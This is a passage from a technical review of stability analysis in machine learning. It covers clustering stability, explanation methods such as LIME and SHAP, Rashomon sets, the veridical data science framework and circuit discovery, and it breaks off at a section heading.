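In practice, k-means starts from random centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It often stops at a local optimum, a solution that further steps can't improve but that isn't the best overall. Different starting centres can lead to different local optima, which von Luxburg calls jumping. She distinguishes this from jittering, where a cluster boundary shifts from one sample to the next, and suspects that jumping affects measured stability more.

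Jumping can help the analyst by making k-means unstable when K is too large. Von Luxburg describes a proof for two well-separated, bell-shaped clusters on a line, with a starting method that puts at least one centre in each. With K = 2, k-means finds the two clusters with high probability. With K = 3, the extra centre starts in either cluster with roughly equal probability and stays there, so the cluster that k-means splits can change from run to run. If the clusters are the same size, two runs disagree about half of the time, and each disagreement affects about half of the points, so the instability is about 0.25. Idealised k-means would be stable at K = 3 if one split were even slightly better than the other.

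This argument means stability can again be used to detect too many clusters, but we can't predict from it whether a result with too few will be stable. Von Luxburg ran k-means with K = 2 on three clusters centred at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7). When the clusters had equal weight, k-means nearly always merged the top two. When the top-right cluster held 60% of the points and the others 20% each, it sometimes merged the top two and sometimes the left two. The result was therefore stable with equal weights and unstable with unequal ones, although K = 2 is wrong in both cases.

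*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, Lebbah and colleagues, 2020) also points out that analysts usually run k-means from many starting points, spread out the initial centres with k-means++, and keep the best result. This makes k-means almost deterministic, so jumping is rare. Von Luxburg had answered the three-cluster example by saying that real k-means is unstable there at K = 2, but Mourer and colleagues find it stable again with careful starts. This defence therefore depends on using k-means badly, because better optimisation brings the result closer to the idealised case.

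### Comparing with data that have no clusters

Von Luxburg shows that average instability rises with K even on evenly spread points, so choosing the K with the lowest instability is biased towards small K. The usual correction is to run the same analysis on data without clusters and divide the instability of the real data by the instability of that reference data. An analyst can make the reference data by shuffling each variable separately, much as in the negative control for feature selection.

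Consensus clustering can have the opposite bias. One summary of its matrix is the proportion of ambiguous pairs, meaning those with an entry between 0.1 and 0.9, and a lower score is better. In the five-point example, four of the ten pairs are ambiguous, so the score is 0.4. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) applied this score to simulated data with a single cluster. The score kept improving up to K = 10, the largest value tried. A likely reason is that with many clusters, most pairs of points are apart in every rerun and so count as unambiguous.

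Their method simulates 100 data sets that have the same correlations between genes as the real data but only one cluster. For each K, it checks how often the simulated data score as well as the real data. They reanalysed seven published data sets on cancer and lupus, and two showed no significant evidence of clusters at any K. The original studies of those two had reported seven subtypes of lupus and seven of breast cancer. The smallest p-values (the chance that data with one cluster would score this well) were 0.15 and 0.27. A stable-looking partition is therefore not enough to establish the subtypes, though this result doesn't prove that they are unreal.

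Normalisation is therefore useful for testing whether there are any clusters, but less clearly useful for choosing K. On simulated data with two to six clusters, choosing K by p-value was right about as often as choosing it by the uncorrected score. A version that compares the real score with the average simulated score was about 10% more accurate, but it could not identify data with only one cluster. John and colleagues acknowledge that their test compares each K with a single cluster, not with the other values of K, and that a significant result doesn't show which clusters in a partition are false discoveries. In the three-cluster example, the instability at K = 2 is close to zero and stays close to zero when divided by the instability of clusterless data.

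### Looking for stable splits inside the clusters

To detect when a clustering has too few clusters, Mourer and colleagues propose that a good clustering should be stable and that none of its clusters should contain a further stable split. If K = 2 has merged two real clusters, clustering the merged group again will separate them the same way each time, which shows that the group should have been split.

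The method adds random noise to the data, reruns the clustering, and measures the agreement with the original result. It then takes each cluster separately and does the same for divisions of it into, for example, two to ten parts. The final score is

Stadion = (stability of the whole clustering) − (average stability of the splits inside its clusters)

with larger clusters counting for more in the average. On three clusters arranged as in the earlier example, with moderate noise, the pattern is

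| K | Stability of the whole | Stability inside the clusters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | High | High | Low |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | Low | Low | Low |

The difference score can separate K = 2 from K = 3, which ordinary stability can't. It is also defined for K = 1, and it correctly gave K = 1 for every simulated data set without clusters.

Mourer and colleagues add noise instead of resampling because, with plenty of data and careful initialization, a new subsample hardly moves the cluster boundaries, so every K can look stable. On two elongated clusters, two older methods based on resampling chose K = 4 or K = 6, while added noise made K = 2 the only stable choice. Too much noise merges clusters that are close together, so they increase it gradually from zero until a single cluster becomes the best answer, and combine the scores from the different noise levels.

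They tested the method on 73 artificial data sets. With k-means, its four versions found the right K on 48 to 56 of them, compared with 45 and 20 for the two resampling methods. The best measure that doesn't use stability found it on 53, so the new method clearly improves on older stability tests but has little advantage over the best alternative. The benchmark was also favourable because they chose data sets that the clustering algorithms could divide well. They added seven real data sets, most of which needed preprocessing before the known classes formed clusters. According to Gan and colleagues, nobody before 2025 had studied how stable the partitions themselves are on real data.

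The new test also needs an algorithm that cuts through dense regions when there is no real gap between groups of points. K-means does this, but single linkage, which joins the nearest points step by step, may instead split off one outlying point, and that split can be stable without revealing any structure. Mourer and colleagues also advise against using the method when K is large relative to the number of points.

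K-means can find the wrong clusters even when K is right. One of the artificial data sets has a large cluster and three small ones. With K = 4, k-means splits the large cluster in two and merges two of the small ones. The two resampling methods chose K = 4, which counted as a success in the benchmark, although it gave the worst clustering of any K from 2 to 5. The new method chose K = 3, which was wrong but gave the clustering closest to the truth.

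## How little stability analysis is used in machine learning, and why

Allen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that stability analysis had not spread widely beyond areas such as feature selection and clustering, but they gave no figures. They also complained more broadly that most people who use interpretation methods don't validate the results at all. Reviews of published papers support both statements, though none counts exactly what either statement describes.

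### What the reviews counted

Most of the counts concern explainable AI, the part of interpretable machine learning that explains how a trained model behaves. Many of its methods, including the popular SHAP and LIME, produce feature attributions, which score each input feature's contribution to a prediction.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 361 papers on explanation methods from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Only two tested consistency, meaning whether two implementations of a model with the same outputs also get the same explanation. About 60 compared explanations with expectations from domain knowledge, and 19 checked whether an explanation survived a slight change to the input. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new method, a third supported it only with examples that looked convincing.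 Even the two consistency tests are not stability analyses, because they compare models with the same outputs, and retraining with new data or a new random seed normally gives a model with slightly different outputs.

A newer review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), found 362 papers that proposed at least one measure of explanation quality. Eleven covered agreement between repeated runs, six covered sensitivity to the explanation method's settings, and 119 covered tests against a known or assumed right answer. The low counts for the first two are limited evidence of neglect, because the review left out papers that only used an existing measure, and a single good measure could serve a whole field. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that consistency has few measures because it is easy to quantify.

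Papers that apply explanation methods to practical problems are a better guide to everyday practice. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) examined 187 of them and found that 152 (81%) did not evaluate their explanations at all, and that five evaluated stability.

Breast cancer research offers the most useful comparison, where some studies cluster patients and others explain predictions, often with data from the same patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 studies that combined several kinds of molecular data, 62 of which used one public collection of tumours. Eleven studies looked for new subtypes, and four of these tested whether their groups were stable under resampling. The other 59 trained models to predict known labels. Of these, 22 offered explanations, but only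 one of the 22 tested whether its explanations were stable, robust or faithful to the model.

| Review | Papers counted | Papers that tested stability or consistency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 361 on explanation methods | 2 | 0.6% |
| *What's meant by explainable model* | 187 that apply explanation methods | 5 | 2.7% |
| Pilodiya and colleagues, explained predictions | 22 | at most 1 | at most 4.5% |
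| Pilodiya and colleagues, new subtypes | 11 | 4 | 36% |

The numbers in the last two rows are small, but the contrast is what we would expect if researchers use stability analysis mainly where their field already has a version of it. Researchers looking for tumour subtypes have had consensus clustering since 2003, while those explaining classifiers have no equally standard procedure.

These percentages depend heavily on which papers a review collects. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of papers introducing a method tested it on human users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched much more widely, through 18,254 papers, and found such tests in 0.7%. A broader search for stability tests might well give a lower share than the table does. Researchers also skip checks other than stability, including these tests on users. In medicine, *Explainable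 AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that fewer than 10% of the studies it reviewed tested reproducibility across data sets or hospitals.

### Why scikit-learn dropped the randomised Lasso

Even in feature selection, the developers of the Python library scikit-learn dropped the method. They deprecated the randomised Lasso, which varies each feature's penalty at random, in version 0.19 (it still worked but gave a warning) and scheduled its removal for version 0.21, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lasso_stability_path*.

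Some users objected, and a discussion began on GitHub, where the developers work, about whether to reverse the decision. Lightrun's *Un-deprecate randomized_l1?* reproduces the main comments. On 4 September 2017, the maintainer Gaël Varoquaux replied that only three users were complaining and the deprecation should stand. He considered the models interesting in theory but unreliable, because "they are unstable and have too many hyper parameters" (settings that the user must choose). He argued that maintaining them took the developers' time without helping users much, and that anyone who wanted them could publish a separate package.

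Varoquaux is one of the two authors listed in *Source code for sklearn.linear_model.randomized_l1*, the module he wanted to remove, so he was not hostile to the idea from the start. He admitted he knew of no replacement for selecting features when there are very many of them. He considered the problem unsolved and found it telling that so many papers had produced no method that people used reliably. Expecting supporters to point to genomics, he cited a comparison from that field in which a simple t-test, which examines one feature at a time, had worked better than sparse methods such as the Lasso.

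On 15 April 2022, a user replied in the same thread that, as they understood it, the genomics comparison had only randomised the samples, whereas the randomised Lasso also rescales the features at random. The comparison therefore didn't quite show that the randomised Lasso was worse. This objection is fair, but it doesn't address the complaints about settings and maintenance.

The complaint about settings is partly justified, and the defaults made the problem worse. An early version of scikit-learn's documentation, *sklearn.linear_model.RandomizedLasso*, gives a default of 200 subsamples, each with 75% of the records, and a selection threshold of 0.25. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound on false discoveries requires half-samples and a threshold π above 0.5. At π = 0.25, the term 2π − 1 in the denominator is negative, so the formula gives no limit. With these defaults, a feature could be missing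 from three quarters of the reruns and still pass. Users also could not set the number of false discoveries to tolerate. Anyone who relied on the defaults got selection frequencies without the error guarantee, much as Efron and Gong had in 1983. Some of the unreliability that users saw may therefore have come from the implementation, though near-copies and correlated noise features cause problems even with good settings.

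Someone published a separate package, whose documentation includes *Randomized LASSO*, but it imported internal parts of scikit-learn that later versions moved or dropped. A user, 1993bio, described the resulting errors and a workaround in *In (stability selection.py) joblib externals are no longer part of scikit learn*. The owner archived the package on 6 December 2023, making it read-only. Other software includes StabilityPy, which offers complementary pairs and can run on graphics processors.

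Varoquaux removed the method partly because few people used it, and the removal presumably reduced its use further. That effect was probably small, since the rerun loop takes only a few lines of code. The removal also can't explain why researchers outside feature selection never adopted the method.

### Other meanings of "stability"

Another possible reason is that machine learning already used the word for other things. In learning theory, algorithmic stability is about how much a model's losses change when one training example changes. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave the standard treatment in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if

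|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_{S∖i}, z)| ≤ β

for every training set S, every removed example i and every new case z. A_S is the model trained on S, A_{S∖i} is the model trained without example i, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how bad a prediction is. If β is small, a model does about as well on examples it has seen as on examples it hasn't. On average, the gap between its training error and its error on new data is at most 2β. Algorithmic stability therefore helps to answer whether predictions generalise.

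A procedure can pass this test and still give unstable findings. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, is a clear example of algorithmic stability because its β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. But if the data contain two nearly identical and equally useful features, A and A′, one subsample might give weights of 0.501 for A and 0.499 for A′, and another might give the reverse. For a patient with A = 1 and A′ = 1.02, the two predictions would be 1.00998 and 1.01002, a negligible difference in practice. An analyst who reports the feature with the largest weight, however, would report A from the first subsample and A′ from the second, so the finding would fail a stability analysis.

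A second meaning is common in explainable AI, where a stable explanation is often one that hardly changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured this by taking an input x and searching nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation of the model's prediction for x. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed how badly explanations could do on such tests. They made changes to images that were too small for a person to notice and left the predicted label the same, yet substantially altered the map of important pixels.

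An input robustness test keeps the trained model fixed, so it is easy to find a procedure that passes perfectly but fails a stability analysis. If the model is linear and the explanation is its list of weights, the explanation is the same for every input, so the ratio is always zero. In the hepatitis study, one rerun kept only ascites and the next kept only bilirubin. Either model would have a perfect score for input robustness, although the two explanations share no variables.

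"Stability" has a third meaning in work on LIME. To explain a prediction, LIME makes random variations of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness* uses "stability" for agreement between such runs and "robustness" for resistance to small input changes. Its stability test is a stability analysis of only the last step, the explanation, because the model being explained never changes.

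| Test | What changes | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Stability analysis | The data, added noise or the seed, for the whole procedure | The findings |
| Algorithmic stability | One training example | Losses on the same case |
| Input robustness | The input to a fixed model | Explanations of single predictions |
| Repeated runs of LIME | LIME's random variations of one input | Explanations of the same prediction |

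Other papers draw the distinction differently. *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* reports on "explanation stability" after adding noise to images and shifting them slightly, which tests input robustness. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* also defines stability as agreement across similar inputs. A reader could easily take a claim of stable explanations in such a paper to mean that the findings would hold after retraining, even though no model was retrained. This also affects the counts above, because some of the five papers in the 2023 review that evaluated stability may have tested only input robustness.

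The rival meanings may have held stability analysis back by making the need for it seem already met, but this is conjecture. Nauta and colleagues counted 19 papers on slight changes to the input and two on consistency, which fits this idea. But input tests take less computation because they don't require retraining, and that alone could explain the difference.

### Costs, standards and incentives

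Researchers sometimes give their reasons for not rerunning an experiment. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* is an example.

The 2026 paper reports a single training run for each setting and explains that this is common practice in language-model pre-training, where repeating full runs with new seeds is often too expensive. Cost can't be the main reason stability analysis is rare elsewhere, because repeated Lasso fits take little time and many of the models in the breast cancer review were trained on data from a few hundred patients.

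Stability analysis also lacks an agreed procedure. Allen and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what to perturb and how to decide which findings are stable, and that there is no consensus on how to measure the accuracy of an interpretation. The anaesthesiology review reports that medical researchers have standard measures of how well a model predicts, but no equivalent for its explanations.

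Researchers could also check explanations by building artificial data with known right answers, or by asking people to mark the parts of an image or text that ought to matter. This helps explain the 119 papers in Dembinsky and colleagues' review. Artificial data properly test the method, but not a particular finding on real data. Human markings are weaker evidence, because a model may have learned to rely on something else, and an explanation that correctly reports this would get a low score.

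The field's incentives probably also discourage stability analysis, but the evidence for this is indirect. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) describes machine learning as a field that advances by comparing methods' predictive scores on benchmarks. A higher score is a clear reason to publish a new method. A stability analysis doesn't raise the score, and it may show that the paper's most interesting finding arose by chance in one run. Researchers therefore lose little by skipping it unless reviewers ask for it. This explanation is plausible, but establishing it would take a survey of researchers or reviewers.

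Researchers often skip reruns even when these would improve the evidence for a predictive score, which complicates the argument from incentives. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 studies of machine learning in healthcare, of which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation. Yet in their own experiments on real data, averaging over 20 random splits reduced evaluation noise as much as using a test set up to about 11 times larger would have. They advise researchers to "split repeatedly". A general reluctance to repeat experiments therefore explains part of the neglect of stability analysis, and only the rest needs an explanation specific to interpretation.

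Varoquaux co-wrote this advice and was also the maintainer who argued against the randomised Lasso. The two positions are compatible. Averaging a score over many splits gives a better estimate of that score for any model, but counting how often a feature is selected is useful only if the frequencies separate real features from false ones, and he doubted that they did.

### The same practice under other names

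Searching only for "stability selection" or "consensus clustering" misses a lot of work that follows the same steps. In *How Many Topics?*, Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014) applied what they called stability analysis to topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as lists of related words. They reran the model on samples of the documents and preferred the number of topics whose word lists agreed best across runs. Choosing the number of topics is close to choosing K in clustering, so the warnings about stable but wrong values of K are relevant too.

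Antoniak and Mimno (2018) ran a similar analysis on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. Scholars use them to study how a group of writers associates ideas, for example by listing a word's nearest neighbours. Retraining on resampled documents changed these neighbours considerably, especially in small collections. Antoniak and Mimno advised users to average over several bootstrap samples and never to rely on a single embedding.

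In medicine, Riley and Collins (2023) recommended that anyone developing a clinical prediction model repeat every step of model building on many bootstrap samples, for example 1,000. Efron and Gong did this with the hepatitis records. But Riley and Collins mainly compare the risks the models predict for the same patient, so their method examines the stability of predictions. The selected variables could change without affecting those risks much, as with A and A′.

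The largest body of related work concerns random seeds. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) gives a short history. Reimers and Gurevych showed that the seed could change the reported results of systems that label words in a sentence, and Henderson and colleagues found large variation in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Bouthillier and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in benchmarks came from data sampling, starting weights and the choice of settings. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a neural network's performance ranged from 77% to 83% depending on the seed and the optimiser. It also notes that recent papers on information retrieval (the study of search systems) still tend to report an average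 without the variance across seeds.

This work made reruns familiar, but it almost always compares scores, and two networks can both be 80% accurate while relying on different features. Some of the rerun models are public. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) analyses the accuracy of a collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their random seed, and of 25 versions of the language model BERT, each pre-trained from a different seed. A researcher could run an interpretation procedure on the same models without training them again.

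### How far the statement still holds in 2026

Some papers now report how closely their explanations agree across reruns. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* trained a model with five random seeds and compared SHAP's ten highest-ranked features from each run. The average Jaccard index was 0.87 on one data set and 0.81 on the other. Two lists of ten that share nine features have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, so the lists were nearly the same. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* found an average correlation of 0.94 between the SHAP values of the 20 most important tokens (words or parts of words) over ten model runs.

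*Explainable artificial intelligence models using SHAP enhanced CatBoost* compared SHAP rankings across the five parts of a cross-validation and found an average rank correlation of 0.91. In an ordinary five-part cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their records, so some agreement is expected, but it isn't guaranteed. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* repeated five-part cross-validation ten times on gene data for 15 types of cancer. It compared the top 100 genes from six explanation methods using the Kuncheva index, which corrects the overlap between two lists for chance. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the predictions get, had a median of about 0.02, barely better than chance. DeepSHAP reached a median above 0.41 for one brain cancer, among the better results.

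These studies use stability to describe an explanation method, whereas stability selection uses it to decide which findings to keep. A reader can't tell from an average Jaccard index of 0.81 which of the ten features to doubt. The analyst could calculate how often each feature was selected across the same five runs, but those frequencies could only be multiples of 0.2.

If Allen and colleagues' statement covers topic models and word embeddings, it was too broad even in 2023, because researchers had been rerunning those models and comparing the findings for years. It was accurate for explanations of trained models, and still seems to be. Pilodiya and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and found at most one such test among 22 studies with explanations. Those studies come from a single medical field, and newer examples suggest that practice is improving, but nobody has yet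 published a count showing that stability analysis is routine.

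## Choosing what to change between reruns

Stability analysis can test any interpretation method only if there is always a suitable change to make between reruns. Finding something to change is easy. A bank that explains its loan decisions with SHAP could vary SHAP's random sampling, which applicants it examines, the training seed, the training records, the type of model or how it cleans its data. But each change tests a different claim, and a finding can hold under one and fail under another.

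| What changes between reruns | What stays fixed | What a recurring finding is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation method's random sampling | The trained model and the input | Whether the method used enough samples |
| The inputs explained | The trained model | How this model treats inputs of this kind |
| The training seed | The data and the training procedure | What the procedure tends to learn from these data |
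| The training data | The training procedure | The population that the data came from |
| The model, among equally accurate ones | The data and the required accuracy | What accurate prediction depends on |
| The analyst's choices | The question | What other competent analysts would find |

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and tells her that the size of the loan was the main reason. This statement is about the model that rejected her, so it can still be true even if a retrained model would have relied on her savings instead. But the bank should get the same explanation if it runs SHAP again on the original model. A researcher might use that model to argue that borrowers with large loans default more often. This claim is about borrowers, so it shouldn't depend on the random seed used in training.

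### Noise in the explanation method

LIME's explanations can vary even when the model and the input stay the same, because each run draws new random variations of the input. LIME then fits a simple linear model to these variations, giving more weight to those close to the original, and often uses the Lasso to keep only a few features.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on breast tumour records with 30 features, then explained its prediction for one tumour 100 times. Each run used 1,000 new variations of that tumour's record and selected five features. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations. Explanations were less consistent for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points. Over 20 runs, the average Jaccard index between the five-feature lists was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that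 share only two features have an index of 0.25.

S-LIME addresses this by generating more variations when two features are too close to choose between reliably. The Lasso adds features one at a time, and S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up is large compared with the margin's sampling error. If the margin is z standard errors and the test requires z*, S-LIME multiplies the number of variations by (z*/z)². For example, it generates four times as many if the margin is 0.8 standard errors and the test requires 1.6. With up to 100,000 variations, the index for the two sepsis patients rose to 1.0 and 0.78.

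Instability of this kind is a numerical error. More computation usually removes it but may never settle a near-tie between two features. A stable LIME explanation can still be poor. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not describe such a network well, even near a single patient.

SHAP has a similar source of noise. It compares predictions with and without a feature. Because the model needs a value for every feature, SHAP fills in the missing ones from a background sample of other records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used separate seeds for training and for drawing a background sample of 100 records, so they could vary each alone. On two data sets with fewer than 1,000 records, retraining generally changed the explanations more. On two data sets with about 45,000 records, changing the background sample had the larger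 effect, so an analyst who varied only the training seed would have missed the main source of disagreement. For one neural network on the larger of two credit data sets, two SHAP runs on the same trained model disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons.

Changing what SHAP estimates can reduce this noise. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the background records with a few cluster centres, SHAP became much more repeatable, but its results often moved away from those computed with all the training records as background. For a decision tree on the larger credit data set, 89% of the top-three lists differed from the full-background list by more than a reference level of disagreement, compared with 6% when the background was an ordinary random sample. Hwang and colleagues don't treat this as an error, because a compressed background defines a different quantity. But an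 analyst who wanted the original quantity could easily mistake the repeatability for accuracy.

### Retraining and equally accurate models

Retraining can change an explanation even when it barely changes the predictions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* describes an experiment that changed only the random seed or a single training example. On a German credit data set, *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports, models with similar accuracy agreed on average on fewer than two of the five most important features. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) tested networks of the same architecture that differed in their seed, in the order of the training examples or in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Their explanations often differed, while those of support vector machines, an older type of classifier, were highly consistent. A likely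 reason is that training a support vector machine has a single best solution, whereas training a neural network can end in many different places. (Seeds also matter for sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to find features inside larger ones.)

Retraining with new seeds produces only the models that the training procedure tends to find. Ridge regression on the nearly identical features A and A′ gives each a weight of about 0.5 in every rerun, so A always looks important. A model with a weight of 1 on A′ and 0 on A would predict almost equally well, but ridge regression never returns it, so retraining can't show that A is unnecessary.

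To test that, an analyst can look at all the models that predict about equally well. This collection is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For a class of models F, such as small decision trees, it is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε}

where L(f) is the model's loss, L* is the lowest loss in the class, and ε is the extra loss the analyst will accept. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method by Fisher and colleagues that calculates a feature's importance in every model in the set and reports the range. In the example, the weight on A runs from about 0 to about 1. If the range for some feature stayed well above zero, every good model in the class would rely on that feature, which is a much stronger finding than its importance in one model.

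For small decision trees, a computer can list the set's members. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree with rankings from the best 10,000. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The single tree's ranking reached a τ of 0.7 on only five data sets, while rankings from the best 100 trees reached it on 17. Rankings agreed more often on which features were in the top five than on the full order.

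A Rashomon set also depends on the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that both the number of models in the set and the range of a feature's importance changed from one bootstrap sample to the next. Its method therefore reports how that importance is distributed across both good models and resampled data.

The choice of F matters too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept SHAP as the explanation method and varied the type of model. Models whose predictions agreed could still have different feature attributions, possibly because SHAP runs each model on artificial records that combine values from different people. Two models that agree on every real record can disagree on these artificial ones.

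### How large the change should be

After choosing what to vary, an analyst still has to decide by how much. In clustering, von Luxburg warns that too large a change can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while too small a change gives "trivial stability", where every rerun returns the same result. She adds that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 records and reports the feature that correlates most strongly with an outcome. Feature A has a correlation of 0.30 and feature B has 0.25. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so a fresh sample of the same size could put B first. Dropping one record at a time would leave A first in nearly every rerun, because a single record typically moves a correlation by only about 0.001. With subsamples of only ten records, the standard error rises to about 0.3, and the order of A and B is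 nearly random. Neither kind of rerun shows how well 1,000 records can separate the two features.

The jackknife leaves out one record at a time, but statisticians then scale up the variation to estimate how much the result would vary across fresh samples. A selection frequency has no such correction. In stability selection, the proof of the error bound requires subsamples of half the data. Most other interpretation procedures have no such theorem, so the analyst needs another reason for choosing a subsample size.

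### Perturbing the analyst's choices

Yu and Kumbier (2019) argue in *Veridical Data Science* that a change to the data should imitate a process that could have produced the data but didn't, and that the analyst should justify the change from knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose. For a weakly dependent time series, for example, this might mean resampling blocks of consecutive records instead of single ones.

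Their framework has three principles: predictability, computability and stability. Predictability is a check against reality, usually on held-out data. Computability concerns whether the analysis is feasible. Stability covers the usual resampling and also human judgement calls, such as how to turn a scientific question into a data problem, how to fill in missing values and which model to fit. Two biologists looking for the molecules that regulate a gene might reasonably measure different things and choose different models. If a conclusion holds under only one biologist's choices, it depends partly on who did the analysis.

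The framework screens the models before it tests stability:

1. Define the finding of interest, the perturbations and a measure of accuracy, and write down the reasons for each choice.
2. Discard models that predict badly.
3. Compute the finding for every remaining combination of model and perturbed data.
4. Report how the finding varies.

In symbols, step 3 produces the collection {T(D, λ) : D ∈ **D**, λ ∈ Λ*}, where T is the finding, **D** contains the perturbed data sets, and Λ* contains the models that passed the screening. Using 100 bootstrap samples of each of two cleaned data sets and three candidate models gives 600 possible results. If one model predicts badly, the analyst drops it and works with the remaining 400. Without the screening, that model's differing results could make a sound finding look unstable.

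Yu and Kumbier accept that the choice of perturbations is subjective, but argue that traditional statistics also relies on judgement when it assumes a probability model, often with little justification. They want analysts to publish their reasons so that others can challenge them. This is fair, but an analyst can still choose several nearly identical alternatives and find that they agree. Combining the results also requires judgement. Keeping only findings that survive every perturbation reduces false discoveries but loses more real findings.

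Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, turn the framework into a workflow with six stages: formulating the problem and collecting data, cleaning and exploring the data, looking for structure such as clusters, predictive modelling, evaluating the results, and communicating them. They recommend keeping several cleaned versions of the data for later stability checks. They also suggest that analysts who consult chatbots reword the prompt, try it on several systems and check the answer against a reliable source.

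Rewolinski and Yu's case study measures how much data cleaning can change a result. Students in a Berkeley statistics course cleaned records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries, following the same instructions and a doctor's advice. Nineteen let their versions be used. Some of these versions dropped nearly a third of the patients, and some kept less than a fifth of the features. Rewolinski and Yu applied the same published rule for ordering CT scans to all 19. The rule's false negative rate (how often it missed serious injuries) ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%.

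They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each version. The false negative rate varied more between the 19 versions than between the bootstrap samples of any single version, partly because of a few outliers. When they fitted a logistic regression to each version instead, the middle half of the 19 rates covered a wider range than the middle half of the bootstrap rates for 14 of the students. Bootstrapping one cleaned data set would therefore have missed a source of uncertainty at least as large as the one it measured. Experienced analysts might disagree less than students, and the study measured error rates, not interpretations. But cleaning can affect an interpretation more directly, because a list of important features can't include one that the analyst has dropped.

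Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies*, applied the framework to a trial of 8,076 patients that compared the painkiller Vioxx with an older drug. They wanted to find patients for whom the difference in side effects was unusually large. Eighteen standard methods for estimating individual treatment effects did poorly across the whole trial, but the groups with the largest estimated effects held up better on held-out patients. Dwivedi and colleagues ranked the methods by how well these groups held up under seven perturbations, then averaged the estimates of the methods that passed. This gave three patient groups for each of two kinds of side effect. As a stronger test, they checked the groups on a test set and on a separate trial of 2,587 patients, which gave further support.

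Analysts can vary only the choices they control. In *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, Alaa and Yu (2024) point out that hospitals often use large general-purpose models through a restricted interface, without knowing how the developer selected the data or trained the model. These hospitals can vary their prompts but not the developer's undocumented choices, and retraining is usually too expensive for them.

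### How researchers find a circuit

For circuits, a researcher can vary the inputs and the search settings without retraining anything. The language models in these studies are transformers, which consist of attention heads (which move information between words) and small networks called MLPs (which process it). Researchers treat these components as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as edges. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, has 32,491 edges. The circuit for choosing a singular verb after a singular noun, for example, would be a small set of these edges.

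Activation patching measures how much an edge matters by interfering with it:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", and measure how strongly it prefers singular verbs to plural ones.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The books on the table", and save the value that passes along each edge.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the value on one edge with the saved one.
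4. Measure how much the preference changes.

The score of edge e is

S(e) = Y(clean prompt, with the corrupted value on e) − Y(clean prompt)

where Y is the strength of the preference. If it drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the score is −0.4. If it stays at 0.6, the score is 0, and the edge doesn't seem to matter for this prompt. Researchers average the scores over many pairs of prompts and build the circuit from the edges with the largest effects.

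Computing exact scores requires a separate run for every edge and prompt, so most researchers use a faster approximation called edge attribution patching, which estimates all the scores together from gradients. A gradient describes how the output responds to a tiny change in a value. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input.

### How much circuits change between reruns

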